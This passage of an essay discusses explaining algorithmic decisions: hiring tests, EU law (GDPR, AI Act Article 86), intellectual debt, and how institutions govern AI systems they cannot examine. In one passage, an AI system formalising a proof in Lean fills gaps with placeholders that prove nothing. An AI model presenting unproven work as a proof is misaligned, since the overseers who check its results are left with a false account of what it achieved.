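Vredenburgh tells the story of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer rejected him, and none explained why. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not know why employers thought the test was relevant, so they would be in a poor position to challenge it.

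Audits can find some unfair decisions without explaining anything to applicants. If a hiring procedure selects one group at 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group, American regulators treat that as evidence of discrimination, and the employer has to justify the procedure. For example, if the most successful group is hired at a rate of 60%, a rate of 48% or less for another group would count as evidence. Vredenburgh accepts that in such cases an explanation may be due only once there is evidence of unfairness. But an audit doesn't tell a rejected applicant how to do better next time.

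Vredenburgh concludes that appeals and explanations depend on each other. People can't tell whether to appeal a decision unless they know the reason for it, and knowing the reason doesn't help them much if they can't appeal.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects that an explanation helps only if people already know which considerations are acceptable. If they could list those in advance, they might write them into a simple rule instead of using the model. But people can often recognise a bad reason they would not have thought to list, as the pneumonia researchers did when they read that asthma lowered the risk of death.

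Cost is a more practical objection. An explanation simple enough for most people may leave out what matters, and writing a detailed one for each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their general rules and that experts help people use them free of charge, as caseworkers do in welfare offices.

An Australian system for detecting overpaid welfare spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised this general rule, people could contest mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own case.

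Some systems may be too complex for even an approximate rule to be useful. Vredenburgh would rule out any such system that imposes serious harms or decides what people are entitled to if the people affected have no way to learn how to meet its criteria.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes some legal controversy over whether this amounts to a right to explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified in case C-203/22 what the GDPR's phrase requires.

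An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on its ruling, whoever is responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person assessed can understand which of their data were used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation. If part of the answer is a trade secret, a regulator or court must see it and decide how much to disclose.

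Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (RGPD, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*).

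The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Amendments published that July, known as the AI Omnibus, kept that date for Article 86 but postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in setting standards and establishing national authorities. Article 86 therefore seems to be in force already but to have little to apply to until December 2027.

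The amended text in *AI Act Documents* also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private bank that adopts a credit model in November 2027 and never redesigns it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply.

Both laws require an account of the decision but don't require anyone to understand the network. Without interpreting the model's weights, a lender could raise the income in an applicant's data, run the model again and truthfully report that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €300 more a month.

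Still, the account has to be true. Suppose a lender explains its network with a simpler model that reaches the same decision in 95% of cases. In the other 5%, the simpler model's reasons can't be the real ones, because they lead to a different decision. Even where the two models agree, they may do so for different reasons. Sheh and Monteath (2026) argue in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that checking compliance with laws like the GDPR requires explanations drawn from the process that made the decision. They add that users may be unable to tell such explanations from rationalisations produced afterwards.

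A loan applicant may need to know very little about the model, but whoever checks the lender's explanations needs to know more. The amended AI Act gives the EU's AI Office suitable powers over the systems it supervises. It can order companies to provide access to those systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent experts to help.

### Institutions that rely on what they can't examine

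Explanations of individual decisions don't show people how an institution uses its power overall. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know about and challenge governing power, which opaque systems may make impossible.

Park (2026) worries in *Automation Without Understanding* that institutions are losing the ability to examine what they rely on. An AI system might advise on military logistics or financial risk and be right so often that staff can no longer do without it. When it makes a recommendation with serious consequences, someone should be able to ask what it optimised, what evidence it left out and whether it answered the right question.

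Park wants the United States to fund more mathematicians and set up public bodies that can evaluate leading AI systems independently. When a serious decision depends on an AI system's claims, Park would also require the system to state them in a form that machines can check. Park accepts that a valid proof may still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question.

European law has slightly loosened its requirements for staff knowledge of AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that organisations once had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but under the AI Omnibus they only have to support its development.

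Some of Park's evidence is already out of date. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. One attempt to formalise the disproof in Lean failed because Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory, and the AI system filled the gap with placeholders that proved nothing. Another team succeeded only by assuming two deep theorems. Park infers that formal verification depends on a supply of trained mathematicians. By November, AI systems had written formal proofs millions of lines long without such gaps, so people now seem to be needed more to judge what the proofs show than to write them.

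Park also makes a broader claim: "A system that nobody understands is a system that nobody can govern."

In 2019 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, described a related danger he called intellectual debt. This debt arises when people use an answer before anyone knows why it works, as doctors did with aspirin, and it ends when someone finds the explanation. One such debt may be harmless, but Zittrain worried that machine learning would create many at once, and that systems nobody understood would interact in ways nobody expected.

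One of his examples involves two Amazon sellers who used software to price the same biology book. Each day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. These rules raised both prices by about 27% a day, enough to take a $50 book past a million dollars in six weeks. A biologist found the cheapest copy on sale for about $1.7 million.

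Anyone could have understood either pricing rule, but nobody was looking at the two together. To prevent failures like this among AI systems, someone has to understand how the systems affect one another, as well as how each one works.

The word "debt" suggests that people can gain the missing understanding later, and Zhu and colleagues describe how. An AI system could repair a service and verify the repair, while an engineer reconstructs the fault in a separate environment to learn what went wrong. Zhu and colleagues warn that pressure from other work could postpone this learning indefinitely, so someone has to be responsible for finishing it. Such a delay seems likely, since a company whose systems work well has little immediate reason to spend money on understanding them.

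### Who needs to understand what

Whether people can govern a system they don't fully understand depends partly on which parts of it they don't understand. Zhu and colleagues distinguish four purposes of understanding and ask what would remain of each if AI systems could produce and check results better than people.

| Purpose | Example | Does the need remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective agency: deciding what to pursue | Someone compares careers and reconsiders their goals | Yes |
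| Effective action: achieving an accepted goal | An engineer finds out why a program fails | Partly; people may still need to know how to use a system and what its limits are |
| Collective governance: making shared choices and answering for them | Community representatives learn who benefits from a public investment and who bears the risks | Yes |
| Epistemic value: understanding for its own sake | Someone studies an AI-generated proof out of curiosity | Yes |

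People in different roles also need different kinds of understanding. In one of Zhu and colleagues' imaginary cases, AI is used to investigate why an energy storage material degrades. The operators need to know the material's safe limits and when to call a specialist. The scientists want to know which of two explanations the evidence supports, even if the answer won't change how anyone uses the material. Neither group has to know how the AI system works internally.

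The classification helps separate these needs, but Zhu and colleagues applied it only to two hypothetical cases and did not measure whether it improved anyone's understanding. They also concede that understanding can't settle conflicts of values or make a decision legitimate.

### Choosing goals and changing them

Suppose a city asks an AI system to shorten the average wait for an ambulance. Of every 100 calls, 90 come from the centre, where the wait is 10 minutes, and 10 come from outlying villages, where it is 15, so the average is 10.5 minutes. The system moves ambulances towards the centre. The wait falls to 7 minutes there but rises to 30 in the villages, and the average falls to 9.3 minutes.

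The system has done what the city asked, and any check against the specification would confirm it. To notice that the goal was bad, someone has to look beyond the average and know why a 30-minute wait matters. The villagers will notice the delays but may not realise that a policy caused them. An AI checker could help by listing every group whose wait had grown. The city would still have to decide whether saving 3 minutes in the centre justified adding 15 in the villages.

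An AI system might try to make that decision too, by predicting what residents would choose. Zhu and colleagues argue that comparing alternatives can help people form their preferences, so residents may have no settled preference to predict. Even an accurate prediction would not have the authority of a vote, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election.

Changing the goal takes power as well as understanding. Councillors may fully understand the problem and still be unable to fix it if the supplier refuses to change the system and the city no longer has dispatchers who can work without it.

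Park's claim is therefore too strong if it means that people must understand a system's internals to govern it. They need to understand the goal, its consequences and the alternatives. But they also need good evidence that what they are told about the consequences is true, and for some AI systems, getting that evidence may require examining the internals.

### Governing experts and machines

People already govern many things they don't understand. Ministers rely on epidemiologists whose models they couldn't check, and building owners rely on lifts they couldn't repair. The comparison with AI is strongest when the AI system, like a lift, has a narrow, stable purpose and results that someone independent can inspect.

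The comparison with human experts is less reassuring for broader uses of AI, because people govern experts partly by demanding reasons from them. American agencies explain the need for a proposed rule when they ask the public to comment on it. British employment law requires employers to give reasons for a dismissal on request. Vredenburgh applies the right to explanation to opaque bureaucracies as well as algorithms, so the argument doesn't depend on holding machines to a stricter standard than people.

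Relying on an AI system is not comparable to relying on a human expert when no person understands the basis for the system's recommendation, as Heidari and Mohseni point out about science. A minister who distrusts one epidemiologist can ask another, but a second AI system may share the first one's mistakes.

Officials may then take the blame for decisions they had no real way to judge. Zhu and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Joshua Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, argues that explanations help people keep meaningful control by letting them justify a course of action and so take responsibility for it.

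An institution can also lose its understanding gradually as people leave. Zhu and colleagues suggest testing for this whenever one team hands an AI system over to another. The new team would have to explain what the system is for, find the right experts and identify the open questions. Receiving the documents would not be enough, because people can have complete records without understanding them.
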